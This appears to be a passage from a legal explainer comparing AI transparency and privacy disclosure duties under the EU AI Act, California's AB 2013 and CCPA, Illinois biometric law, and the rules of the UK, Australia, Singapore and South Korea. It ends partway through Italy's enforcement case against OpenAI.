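The European Commission's guidelines are quite strict about the form of this notice, although they aren't binding. People must get a clear notice no later than the first exchange. A sentence in the terms and conditions isn't enough, and neither is calling the chatbot an "assistant". One notice will usually do, but in riskier settings, such as health advice or complaints handling, the provider will probably have to add reminders. Providers can leave the notice out if it's obvious that people are dealing with an AI, as with a coding tool sold only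 to professional developers. They can't leave it out for a helpdesk chatbot if customers may mistake its replies for a person's.

However, the duty depends on whether a system interacts with people, not on whether it uses their data. The guidelines list transcribing customer calls for behavioural analysis as outside Article 50(1). A customer who talks to a human employee therefore has no right under that provision to be told that software is analysing the call.

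The same limit applies to AI agents. If Claire emails her brother and his AI agent replies, the agent must identify itself as AI and name him as the person it acts for. If the agent only reads her email, it doesn't interact with her, so she presumably gets no notice.

#### Faces and voices

Article 50(3) comes closer to privacy law. It covers emotion recognition, which infers feelings or intentions from biometric data such as a face or voice, and biometric categorisation, which uses such data to sort people into categories such as age. Deployers must inform everyone exposed to these systems, including children. This duty applies to both live and recorded data. The European Commission suggests a sign at each entrance to an exhibition room where cameras estimate visitors' ages.

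The sign has to mention the system, but not why the museum uses it or what else happens to the images. The guidelines leave those points to data protection law. The GDPR already requires a notice when a camera records identifiable people, so Article 50(3) mostly adds a requirement to mention the AI. This is still useful, because visitors who see a camera will probably think of security rather than software that guesses their age.

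The act bans some of these systems outright, including most emotion recognition at work and in schools. It also makes an exception for systems that the law permits for detecting or investigating crime.

#### Artificial content

Providers must also add machine-readable marks to AI-generated images, audio, video and text, and deployers must visibly label deepfakes. These labels protect the audience more than the person shown. When a travel company uses an AI likeness of a model in an advertisement, viewers can tell from the label that the picture is artificial, but not whether the model agreed to it.

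The AI Act's labelling duty doesn't apply to people acting in a personal capacity. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a list of questions and answers, gives the example of someone who makes deepfakes privately and spreads them on social media. A pupil who makes fake nude pictures of a classmate therefore doesn't have to label them, though other laws may well forbid the pictures.

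### AI at work and in decisions about people

The act classes AI as high-risk in areas where mistakes can do serious damage, such as hiring, monitoring workers, grading exams, credit scoring, welfare benefits, and the pricing of life and health insurance. Deployers in these areas will have to give people information that the GDPR doesn't always guarantee.

Under Article 26(7) of the AI Act, employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. Under Article 26(11), deployers must tell people when such a system makes or helps to make decisions about them. The GDPR's special notice is narrower because it covers only decisions that a computer makes alone. If a bank employee refuses a loan after weighing an AI credit score with other documents, the GDPR would require the bank to disclose that it uses the customer's data, but probably not to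 explain the logic of the score. The AI Act would require the bank to tell the customer that it had used the system.

Under Article 86, the customer could then require the bank to explain clearly what part the AI played and the main elements of the decision. This right covers decisions with legal or similarly serious effects that people believe have harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so the Austrian phone customer whose credit assessment was fully automated would still rely on the GDPR.

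The explanation depends on the notice, because few people will ask how an AI system influenced a decision if nobody has told them that it did.

### Which duties apply now

The amendment of July 2026, Regulation 2026/1744, postponed the rules for high-risk systems but left most of Article 50 on schedule. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the changes in the text of the act.

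| Duty | Who must tell whom | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| AI is answering, Article 50(1) | Provider to the people who interact with it | August 2, 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks, Article 50(2) | Provider to anyone who checks the content | August 2, 2026; December 2, 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, Article 50(3) | Deployer to everyone exposed | August 2, 2026 |
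| Deepfakes and some published text, Article 50(4) | Deployer to the audience | August 2, 2026 |
| High-risk AI at work, Article 26(7) | Employer to workers and their representatives | December 2, 2027; August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
| High-risk AI in decisions, Article 26(11) | Deployer to the person concerned | December 2, 2027 |
| Explanation on request, Article 86 | Deployer to the person affected | Unclear |
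| Summary of training data, Article 53(1)(d) | Provider of a general-purpose model to the public | August 2, 2025; August 2, 2027 for models already on the market |

The start date for Article 86 is unclear because the amendment didn't expressly postpone it. On a literal reading, the right has applied since August 2, 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them don't apply until December 2027. A court could rule that no system counts as high-risk yet, or that the act's list is clear enough to use now. The first ruling seems more likely, but a customer refused a loan can still ask for an explanation without losing anything.

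The postponement also means that more systems may remain exempt after the new date. Under Article 111(2), the rules for high-risk systems won't apply to a system already in use when they take effect, unless its design later changes significantly. An employer that introduces software for ranking job applicants in November 2027 might therefore never have to disclose it under the AI Act. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case.

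Breaches of Articles 26 and 50 can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the lower of the two figures is the limit. The same maximum applies to providers of general-purpose models, whom the Commission has been able to fine since August 2, 2026. Article 86 isn't on the act's list of breaches with a fixed maximum, so each country generally sets the penalty for breaching it. The GDPR's maximum fine for failing to inform people is higher, at €20 million or 4% of turnover.

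### The summary of training data

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can do many different tasks. Article 53(1)(d) requires their providers to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used for training. The AI Office (2025), the Commission department responsible for enforcing the act, explains that the summary should be broad in scope and not technically detailed. It should help copyright holders and others enforce their rights while respecting trade secrets.

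Providers have to fill in a standard form, the European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025). It first covers the provider's name, the model, and the types and overall size of the data, then each source in turn.

For data scraped from websites, the provider must state whether it used crawlers, name them, and describe how they behaved and when they collected the data. It must also describe the kinds of site scraped and list the top 10% of domains by amount of content scraped. Small companies need only list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. This list will include large platforms and newspapers, but hardly any personal blogs or patients' forums, where people often write about more private things.

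The provider can describe other companies' private datasets in general terms if the datasets aren't publicly known. If a dating site quietly gave its members' photos to a model developer, as OkCupid did with Clarifai, the developer might mention only a private collection of images in the summary.

The questions about users are even shorter. The provider answers yes or no to whether it trained on people's interactions with the model, such as their prompts, and whether it trained on data from its other services. It then describes those services in general terms. A "yes" from OpenAI would confirm what Claire's brother could already read in the privacy notice. He wouldn't learn whether the developer had used his message, and the summary wouldn't mention the setting that could have kept it out of training.

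The template also has no separate question about whether the training data contains personal data. This omission makes sense if its main readers are copyright holders, whom the European Commission's *General FAQ* gives as its example of people with a legitimate interest. A publisher can look for its own domain and negotiate or sue, but individuals rarely own a domain, and their data is spread over sites they don't own.

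#### An example: Apertus

ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre published a summary for Apertus, an open language model they released in September 2025. Apertus is about as favourable an example as one could find, because its developers used only openly available data, much of it from FineWeb and similar collections that others had compiled from web pages. They also replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with placeholders, and gave people an address for requesting removal of personal data.

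Someone with the skill and storage space could download these collections and search for her own name. The woman who once wrote about her divorce on a forum could in theory find her post this way, but the summary only directs her to collections containing trillions of words, and she would have to search them herself.

Apertus also shows a weakness in the form. The detailed questions about scraping concern crawlers that the provider used itself or paid someone to use. A provider that downloads a public collection of scraped pages can give the collection's name and a link without listing the sites in it. Two models trained on the same pages can therefore have very different summaries.

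The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes the template as a "common minimal baseline", so providers may publish more. The EDPB wants developers who scrape to provide a searchable list of web addresses, which would be far more useful to individuals than a list of the largest domains.

### California's training data law

California has a similar law, AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers of generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or other content, if Californians can use the system. They must post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets on their website. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) quotes a court's description of the law, according to which the summary has to address twelve topics:

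- the sources or owners of the datasets, and whether the developer bought or licensed them;
- how the datasets serve the system's purpose;
- the types of data and the approximate number of data points;
- whether the datasets include material protected by copyright, trademark or patent;
- whether they include personal information, and whether they include aggregate consumer information;
- any cleaning or other changes the developer made;
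- the period of collection, and whether it continues;
- when the developer first used the datasets;
- whether it used synthetic data, which is artificially generated.

California requires developers to say whether their training data includes personal information, and the EU template does not. For large models the answer will nearly always be yes, because text from the open web is full of names. That answer doesn't show whose information it is, where it came from or how to get it removed. The EU's list of domains is more helpful to people who know where they have posted.

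CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a page by an advocacy group that supports the law, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are working to comply. Both companies had already described their training data in the reports they publish with new models:

| Developer and report | Sources named |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 (August 2025) | Public internet data; data from partners; material that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate |
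| Anthropic, Claude 4 (May 2025) | Public internet data up to March 2025; non-public data from third parties; data from labelling services and contractors; chats of users who had opted in; data generated internally |

These descriptions identify data sources only in broad terms. Anthropic's is more informative because it gives a cut-off date and distinguishes users from paid contractors, but readers can't tell whether "non-public data from third parties" means licensed newspapers or customer records. A developer could probably cover most of AB 2013's topics just as broadly, because the law requires only a high-level summary.

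#### xAI's challenge

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in December 2025 to stop the law. The company argues that training datasets are valuable because they are secret, and calls the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). xAI also invokes its constitutional right to free speech, as IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) explains.

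On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that he found xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win. The law firm Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026) cautions that the ruling doesn't mean the judge found the law constitutional.

xAI appealed. Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reports that the company called the decision "flawed from top to bottom". Several groups have filed briefs in support of California. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that large technology companies control what the public can learn about their systems, and that transparency laws can break this monopoly. CAIDP expected the appeals court to rule before the end of 2026.

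The trade-secret argument is plausible for a detailed list of suppliers, which competitors could use to build a similar dataset. It is much weaker for the items that matter to privacy, because a competitor gains very little from learning that a dataset contains personal information or that the developer is still collecting data.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since January 22, 2026. Its transparency rules are almost entirely about telling people that AI is in use. Under Article 31, companies must tell users in advance that a product or service runs on generative AI or "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that can significantly affect people's lives or rights. They must also label AI-generated output, and the label must be clear if the output looks real.

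The Korean law firm Shin & Kim explains that companies can give the advance notice in their terms of use. Koreans who accept the terms without reading them may therefore use a chatbot for months without noticing the disclosure, although the labels on its output should help. In the EU, notice in the terms of use alone would not satisfy Article 50(1).

The duty applies to businesses that provide AI products or services directly, including foreign ones with Korean users, according to Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content*. It doesn't apply to the users. If an employer buys software to assess job applicants, the seller must inform the employer, but Article 31 might not require anyone to notify the applicants.

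The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000). Park (2026) reports that the government is waiving fines for the first year. According to Shin & Kim, the grace period will last at least a year and also covers investigations and orders to correct violations.

### One chatbot under each law

Suppose an online furniture shop sells on instalments in France, California and South Korea. Its customer service chatbot comes from a software supplier, which runs it on a large developer's model. Claire, a customer in France, types: "I've been off work since my Huntington's diagnosis. Can I pay the next instalment late?"

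The shop stores the chat for a year, and its staff read a sample to check quality. The supplier keeps a copy to improve its software.

| Law | What becomes visible | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 50(1) | AI writes the replies | Claire, when the chat opens |
| AI Act, Article 50(3) | Emotion recognition is running, if she phones instead and software judges her mood from her voice | Claire, at the start of the call |
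| AI Act, Article 53(1)(d) | The main sources of the model's training data | Anyone who finds the developer's summary |
| AI Act, Articles 26(11) and 86 | The shop uses AI to assess her creditworthiness, if it does; on request, the part AI played in a refusal | Claire, probably from December 2027 |
| California's AB 2013 | A general description of the training data, including whether it contains personal information | Anyone who visits the developer's website |
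| South Korea's AI Basic Act, Article 31 | The service runs on generative AI | The shop's Korean customers, possibly in the terms of use |
| GDPR, Article 13 | Who receives her message, why, for how long, and how she can object | Claire, in the shop's privacy notice |

Only the GDPR notice tells Claire where her message goes. "You are chatting with an AI" would be true whether the shop deleted the chat after an hour, kept it for ten years or passed it to an insurer. It could even mislead her slightly, because she might assume that no human will read the chat and write more openly about her illness.

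The laws on training data don't fill this gap. The model developer's summaries describe how it built the model before Claire wrote to the shop. If the supplier later trains on customers' chats, AB 2013 may require it to disclose that it trained on personal information, because the law also covers companies that substantially modify a system. In the EU, a supplier that adapts a model only slightly usually doesn't have to publish a summary.

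Whether Article 50(3) applies also depends on the type of chat. If the software infers from Claire's typed words that she is upset, the article doesn't apply, because the software isn't using biometric data. If it infers this from her voice, she must be told only that the system is running. Whether the shop stores the result in her customer file is again a matter for the privacy notice.

The AI Act has one advantage over privacy law in that its notice must appear in the chat itself. The GDPR requires much more information, but the shop can put most of it behind a link that Claire may never open. The shop could use the AI notice to tell her the most important part: "You are chatting with an AI. Our staff and our software supplier may read this chat, so please leave out medical details."

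## What do privacy laws in the United States and other countries require?

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so most American companies have no nationwide duty to disclose that they use people's data for AI. Federal law mainly holds companies to what they have already told people. Some states require notice or consent regardless of what a company promised. The United Kingdom, Australia and Singapore have general privacy laws, but in some cases that matter for AI they require less disclosure than the GDPR.

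### Broken promises

The main federal rule is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in business. The FTC applies it to privacy notices much as it does to advertisements, although the section doesn't mention privacy or AI.

A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead people who act reasonably, and if the misleading point is material. The FTC's policy statement on advertising (2016) defines a point as material if it would probably affect what people do or decide. A practice can be deceptive even if the company didn't intend to mislead anyone. The lawyer Lindsey Tonsager explains that the FTC charged OkCupid with deception because the site had shared photos in a way that contradicted its privacy notice.

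A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that people can't reasonably avoid, and if the benefits don't outweigh the injury. This test doesn't require a broken promise, so in principle the FTC could use it against secret AI training, but proving the injury would be difficult. In its 1980 policy statement on unfairness, the agency wrote that substantial injury usually means lost money or a danger to health or safety, and that emotional distress alone won't ordinarily be enough. People whose photos help to train a model may object strongly even though they have lost no money.

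### Changing the promise afterwards

Rewriting a privacy notice before AI training starts may not be enough to avoid the deception rule. *AI (and other) Companies*, an FTC blog post from February 2024, warns that it may be unfair or deceptive for a company to start training AI on customers' data and tell them only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms or privacy policy. Mondaq's *FTC Warns About Changing Terms of Service or Privacy Policy* summarises the FTC's view as being that a business can't collect data under one set of commitments and then drop them unilaterally.

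Security Boulevard's *FTC Warns AI Companies About Changing Policies to Leverage User Data* (2024) notes that the FTC cited an older case against Gateway Learning, which sold the reading course Hooked on Phonics. Gateway had promised not to share customers' data with other companies without their consent, but it later changed its policy and rented out data it had collected under the old one. The 2004 settlement required Gateway to hand over the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals and to get customers' opt-in consent before sharing any more of the old data.

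The sum was tiny, but the reasoning applies well to AI. People gave the company their data because of a promise, and once it has the data, they can't avoid the new use by switching to another company.

The warning applies most clearly to changes that are both quiet and retroactive. Zoom's 2023 terms, which hardly anyone noticed for five months, nearly fit that description. GitHub is much harder to accuse of secrecy because it announced its training in advance. Google's email about search history falls somewhere between the Zoom and GitHub cases.

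The post isn't binding, and the FTC has had new leadership since 2025, but the position doesn't depend on the post because the FTC was already applying it twenty years earlier. VentureBeat's *The FTC warned about quiet TOS changes for AI training* criticizes the warning as late, citing a change Google made in July 2023.

### The company that promises little

Suppose two American photo apps both train a model on their users' pictures. One had written, "We will never use your photos to train AI." The other had written, "We may use your content to improve our services and develop new technologies." The first app clearly deceived its users. The second probably didn't, because its statement is true, even though its users learned no more about the training. Section 5 of the FTC Act therefore gives lawyers a good reason to write vague notices, which European regulators tell companies to avoid.

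The FTC can treat an omission as deception. In 2009 it brought a case against Sears, which had offered customers $10 to install software that tracked their "online browsing". The software also recorded data such as online bank statements and prescription records. Sears disclosed this only deep in a long licence agreement, which the FTC considered inadequate because the short description had misled customers about what the software did.

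The FTC has a harder time bringing a case against a company that doesn't describe its data use. In a 1984 case about tractors that could spray burning fuel on their drivers, the FTC decided that the manufacturer's silence about the danger was unfair but not deceptive. An unfairness claim requires substantial injury, which the FTC could prove because drivers had suffered severe burns and one had died. Few cases of undisclosed AI training would involve injuries nearly that serious.

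Federal law is stricter in a few fields. Hospitals must give patients a notice of how they use medical records. Websites for children under 13 need a parent's consent to collect a child's data. Rules with an April 2026 compliance deadline also require separate consent before these websites give the data to another company to train AI. For most adults using most services, however, any duty to disclose comes from their state's law.

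### Notice in California

About twenty US states now have general privacy laws. The best known is the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), which has applied since January 1, 2020. It covers businesses with annual revenue above roughly $26 million and some smaller ones that buy or sell a lot of personal data.

A business that collects data from Californians must tell them, at or before collection, what kinds of data it collects, for what purposes, whether it sells or shares the data, and how long it keeps the data. It must give this notice even if it has never promised anything about the data. People can learn more about their own data from this notice than from the summary of training data that AB 2013 requires from AI developers.

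The CCPA also requires a business to get consent before using data in a new way that people wouldn't reasonably expect and that isn't compatible with the purpose it disclosed. In an example from California's regulations that is very close to the photo app, people who hand over data for cloud storage have little reason to expect the company to use it to develop an unrelated face recognition service. A search function within the same app would be easier to defend.

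The CCPA has a large gap for AI because it doesn't count most publicly available information as personal information. A developer that scrapes a public post by someone in Los Angeles usually doesn't have to notify her. Under the GDPR, the developer would at least have to publish a notice.

Connecticut's privacy law is more direct and, since July 1, 2026, has required the companies it covers to state in their privacy notices whether they collect, use or sell personal data to train large language models. A company can't satisfy this rule with a sentence about improving its services. But the rule covers only large language models, so a photo app that trains software to recognise objects could leave that training out of its notice.

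### Notice before automated decisions in California

California will soon require businesses that use automated decisionmaking technology to give a second notice. The rules took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology (ADMT)*. Fisher Phillips' *New California Regs Will Impact Your AI and Privacy Policies* explains that businesses already using the technology have until January 1, 2027 to issue the notices. Those that start later must give notice before they use it.

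The rules cover significant decisions about loans, housing, education, jobs and healthcare. The notice must state the specific purpose, and Paul Hastings' *Long-Awaited CCPA Regulations Take Major Step Toward Effectiveness* stresses that generic terms are not enough. The notice must also explain how the system uses people's data to reach a decision, that they can usually opt out, and what happens if they do.

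The law firm Littler calls these the strictest American requirements for employers that use AI in decisions about staff. Many employers may still avoid them, because the rules apply only if software replaces or nearly replaces human judgement. According to Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*, a decision falls outside the rules if a human reviewer understands the output, weighs it with other information and has the authority to change the result. A bank employee who considers an AI credit score alongside payslips would probably meet that standard. The customer would then have no right to this notice, although she would get one under the EU AI Act from December 2027.

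An earlier draft would also have required businesses to notify people and let them opt out when using their personal data to train certain decision-making systems. The agency dropped this requirement in 2025. It would have been one of the few American rules to directly address training on data a company already holds.

Akin (2025), another law firm, warns that President Trump's executive order of December 11, 2025 on state AI laws could affect the California rules. The order can't repeal a state rule by itself, but it directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

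### Written consent in Illinois

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 is older than the current wave of AI and much stricter than the CCPA. It covers fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of face or hand geometry. Before a private company obtains any of these, it must do three things:

- inform the person in writing that it is collecting or storing the data;
- state in writing the specific purpose and how long it will keep and use the data;
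- get a written release, which can be an electronic signature.

Silence therefore doesn't count as consent, and an opt-out switch isn't enough. A photo app that only recognises dogs and beaches wouldn't need a release. If it grouped pictures by the faces in them, it would need a release from each user whose face it scanned, and probably from any of their friends it could identify. A note-taking tool may also need releases if it creates voiceprints to tell speakers apart.

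People can sue under the act without waiting for a regulator, and can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that they don't have to show any harm beyond the violation itself. In that case, the amusement park operator Six Flags had taken a 14-year-old's thumbprint for a season pass. His mother said that nobody had told her beforehand or asked her to sign anything. Since 2024, each person can recover only once from a company for repeated scans of the same kind, which considerably limits the total.

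The act doesn't help everyone whose face ends up in a dataset. An OkCupid user in Illinois sued Clarifai over the photos, but a federal judge dismissed the case in 2021 because the company had too few ties to the state. The act also exempts government agencies and many banks.

### Why old recording laws now apply to AI

Under federal law, one person in a conversation can usually record it without telling the others. About a dozen states, including California, require everyone's consent. California passed its law in 1967, decades before AI note-takers existed, to stop wiretapping and hidden microphones.

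Lawyers now use it against AI because many tools bring another company into the conversation. When a shop's employee takes notes during a call, only the shop and the customer are involved, but if the shop uses an AI tool, the supplier may receive every word. The customer can then argue that the supplier is a stranger listening in, while the supplier will answer that its tool is only a recording device the shop operates. Plaintiffs have made this kind of argument in the Otter and Sharp HealthCare cases, and others have made it about website chat windows.

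California's wiretapping law also allows people to sue for $5,000 per violation without proving that they lost money. The CCPA, the state's main privacy law, allows individuals to sue only over certain data breaches. Someone in California who learns that an AI tool transcribed her call therefore has a much better chance in court under the wiretapping law.

In *Ambriz v. Google*, people who had phoned customer service at companies including Verizon and Hulu said they hadn't known that Google was listening. Google supplied software that transcribed the calls as they happened and suggested replies to the staff. On February 10, 2025, Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss the case. She held that Google could count as a third party because it was capable of using the calls for its own purposes, such as improving its AI models. The callers didn't have to show at that stage that Google had done so.

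The ruling let the case continue but didn't establish that Google had broken the law. Other judges in California have asked whether the supplier actually used the conversation for its own purposes, which is much harder for a customer to find out. If the furniture shop's chatbot supplier had promised to use chats only to answer customers but could technically train on them, a Californian customer might win under the test in the Google ruling but lose under the other one.

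Companies can protect themselves by telling people at the start that an AI supplier will receive the conversation, and by letting them refuse. A warning that "this call may be recorded" might not be enough, because it doesn't mention another company. California's wiretapping law has thus produced something close to a duty to disclose AI tools. In October 2025 another federal judge, Vince Chhabria, called the law "a total mess" in a case about website tracking and urged the state's legislature to rewrite it.

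The recording laws protect only people who take part in the conversation. When Claire's brother types her diagnosis into a chatbot, she isn't a party to the chat, so these laws don't require her consent.

### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, so British companies have broadly the same duties to inform people as EU companies. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed some details, and its main data protection rules took effect on February 5, 2026.

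In the UK, a company no longer has to tell people about a new purpose for data it collected from them if that purpose is scientific research and informing them would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. It must still protect their rights, for example by publishing the information it would have given them. The EU allows this exemption only for data the company got from other sources.

The act defines scientific research broadly. The research can be commercial and privately funded, and can include developing technology, as long as it can "reasonably be described as scientific". A company that studies old medical scans to develop a new way of finding tumours could well qualify. A company that trains a photo search function for its app is doing ordinary product development, which is harder to describe as science. A court might also question whether writing to users is disproportionate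 when the company has their email addresses.

The act also lets companies make fully automated decisions in more situations, including on the basis of legitimate interests, unless sensitive data is involved. But they must inform people about significant automated decisions and let them contest the result or ask for a human to step in. For example, a British phone company doesn't need a customer's consent to let software refuse her a contract, though it must tell her that the decision was automated.

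### Australia

Australia's new duty starts on December 10, 2026. It applies to organisations covered by the Privacy Act, which exempts most businesses with a turnover of A$3 million or less. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the national privacy regulator, published material explaining the duty in September.

An organisation must describe its automated decisions in its privacy policy if three conditions are met. It has arranged for a computer program to make a decision or to contribute to one substantially and directly. The decision could significantly affect someone's rights or interests, and the program uses personal information about that person. According to OAIC's *Chapter 1 APP 1 Open and transparent management of personal information*, the policy must then state:

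- the kinds of personal information the programs use;
- the kinds of decisions that programs make alone;
- the kinds of decisions to which programs contribute substantially and directly.

The duty is broader than California's because it applies even when a human makes the decision. In one of the regulator's examples, a rental company's software collects an applicant's information, calculates a suitability score and shows it to the employee assessing the application. The company has to cover this use of software in its policy, even if the employee makes the decision. It could write: "We use software to score rental applications from your income, rental history and references. An employee makes the final decision." Even a spreadsheet with automated formulas can count as a computer program, according to HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes*.

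However, the company has to disclose this only in its privacy policy. It doesn't have to tell a family it turns down that software scored their application. The family would have to find the policy themselves, and it would describe the scoring only in general terms. HopgoodGanim Lawyers also point out that the new rules don't create a general right to have a human review the decision. Organisations can leave out commercially confidential details, but the regulator doesn't accept that the mere use of a program is confidential.

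The duty doesn't cover training itself, and neither do the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. Under Australia's older rule on secondary use, a company that wants to train on old customer data generally needs consent unless the new use is related to the original purpose and people would reasonably expect it.

Transparency failures can cost an organisation up to A$66,000, according to MinterEllison's *OAIC ramps up privacy enforcement*. The reform bill that the Australian government introduced in 2024 didn't give individuals a direct right to sue for breaches of the privacy principles, as Mallesons' *Data Wars Part III* explains. Since June 10, 2025, people have been able to sue over serious invasions of privacy. They needn't prove damage, but the invasion must be intentional or reckless, according to MinterEllison's *Statutory tort for serious invasions of privacy comes into force*. A missing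 disclosure in a privacy policy would seldom meet that test by itself.

### Singapore

Singapore is more permissive about scraping than the EU but, on paper, quite strict about vague notices. On July 20, 2026, its Personal Data Protection Commission issued guidelines on using personal data for generative AI. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but Rajah & Tann Asia, in *Navigating the Collection and Use of Personal Data in Generative AI Development* (2026), expects them to play a key role when the commission decides whether a company has broken the law.

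Developers can collect publicly available personal data for training without consent. If the woman who wrote about her divorce had posted on an open forum, a developer in Singapore could use the post without asking or telling her. In the EU, the developer would have to pass a balancing test and publish a notice.

The answer is less clear if the forum has a digital barrier, such as a paywall, a login or software that blocks crawlers. The developer must then consider what the barrier is for, how hard it is to get past, and whether the same data is freely available elsewhere. If someone could reasonably argue that the post isn't public, the developer must write down its reasoning. This requirement may discourage careless scraping, but the woman won't receive a copy of the reasoning.

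Companies that want to train on their own users' data may need consent. Baker McKenzie (2026) reports that a general reference to "new product development" isn't enough to get consent for large-scale training. The notice must mention AI development explicitly and let users understand which data the company will use, how it will use them, and what the model will do. A company also can't make consent to training a condition of using its service, beyond what is reasonable for providing the service to them.

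The photo app's sentence about improving services and developing new technologies would therefore fail Singapore's strict wording rule. But the company behind the app might not need consent, because Singapore's law has exceptions for research and for business improvement, which includes improving existing products and developing new ones. The company could rely on the business improvement exception if it showed that it needs identifiable photos and that a reasonable person would find the use appropriate. It would then not have to give users an AI-specific notice, because that requirement applies only when a company relies on consent. How much the wording rule protects people depends largely on how broadly the regulator reads the exceptions.

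Individuals in Singapore can sue if a breach of the law directly causes them loss or damage. The country's highest court decided in 2022 that emotional distress can count, but that losing control of one's data doesn't count on its own. Someone who is only annoyed that a company trained an AI model on her messages would probably lose.

### The rules compared

| Law | Whom the company must tell | Does it need consent? | Can an individual sue? |
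|---|---|---|---|
| US, Section 5 of the FTC Act | Nobody in general, but it must not mislead people | Usually not; a quiet change to the use of old data is risky without it | No |
| California, notice at collection | People whose data it collects | Only for unexpected, incompatible new purposes | Only over some data breaches |
| California, automated decisions (from January 1, 2027) | People facing a significant decision with little human involvement | No, but people can usually opt out | No |
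| Illinois, biometric data | Everyone whose biometric data it obtains | Yes, in writing | Yes |
| California, recording law | Everyone in a confidential conversation | Yes, from everyone | Yes |
| United Kingdom | People whose data it uses, with exceptions such as some research | Not if another legal basis applies | Yes, for damage or distress |
| Australia, automated decisions (from December 10, 2026) | Anyone who reads its privacy policy | No | Not for a missing description alone |
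| Singapore, AI training | Its own users, if it relies on their consent | Not for public data; for users' data, unless an exception applies | Yes, for loss or distress |

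## Are the disclosure duties enforced?

Regulators enforce the disclosure duties, but seldom with fines that last. In March 2026, a court overturned the best-known European fine over undisclosed AI training, €15 million against OpenAI, because the wrong country's regulator had imposed it. Emergency orders and negotiations have changed AI products faster than fines have, sometimes within weeks, but they have usually left existing models in use.

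### Italy's case against OpenAI

On March 20, 2023, a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's chats. News of the bug prompted Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, to examine the whole service. On March 30 it issued an emergency order that stopped OpenAI from using the personal data of people in Italy. The Garante objected, among other things, that OpenAI hadn't properly informed its users or the other people whose data it had collected, and that it had no legal basis for training on their data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy.

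On April 11 the Garante agreed to suspend the order if OpenAI met nine conditions, which Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) sets out in full. To inform people better, OpenAI had to:

- publish a notice explaining the training to users and non-users;
- link to the notice where new users could read it before registering;
- give both groups a way to object;
- run a campaign on radio, television, the internet and in newspapers, telling Italians that it had probably collected their data for training.

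OpenAI published a new notice and an objection form, and ChatGPT was back by April 28, according to Garante Privacy's *Press Room*. By the May 15 deadline for its publicity campaign, OpenAI had given one newspaper an interview with its chief technology officer, bought space in two newspapers and put up a web page. It hadn't agreed any of this with the Garante, although the order required it to. The Garante protested, and it later judged OpenAI's plans for further publicity unlikely to reach enough people.

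#### What the Garante found

In its final decision of November 2, 2024, the Garante examined the privacy notice in force when it blocked ChatGPT. The notice was only in English, and the link on the registration page was placed so that people couldn't read the notice before entering their data. It covered what OpenAI did with data from people's use of ChatGPT, but didn't explain the training of its models.

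OpenAI replied that the notice mentioned using chats to "improve" and "develop" its services. The Garante answered that readers wouldn't connect these words with training generative AI, because online services routinely say they use data to improve. OpenAI also pointed to a pop-up and two help articles, which the Garante accepted as useful additions but not as substitutes for the notice.

OpenAI cited research papers, technical documents and blog posts it had published since 2019 as information available to non-users. The Garante saw no reason why ordinary people would have looked for them. It also found it contradictory for OpenAI to claim both that ChatGPT's popularity was a surprise and that the public could have learned about the training from specialist publications. The Garante's reasoning is convincing here, since someone who had never heard of OpenAI could hardly have followed its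 research.

| Violation | Part of the fine |
|---|---|
| Failure to inform people, no documented legal basis before launch, and no age checks | €9 million |
| Failure to run the 2023 campaign as ordered | €5.68 million |
| Failure to report the March 2023 fault to the Garante | €320,000 |

The Garante considered the failure to inform people the most serious of the three violations in the first row. OpenAI received over a third of the fine, shown in the second row, for not informing the public even after it was ordered to.

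The Garante also ordered a new campaign lasting six months, but OpenAI never had to run it. The campaign would arguably have been the more useful part of the decision for people who don't use ChatGPT and would never visit OpenAI's website, but might hear an announcement on the radio.

#### Why the court annulled the decision

OpenAI appealed against the fine and the campaign. The appeal suspended the campaign automatically. On March 21, 2025, a court in Rome suspended the fine too, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full €15 million. On March 18, 2026, the court annulled the whole decision.

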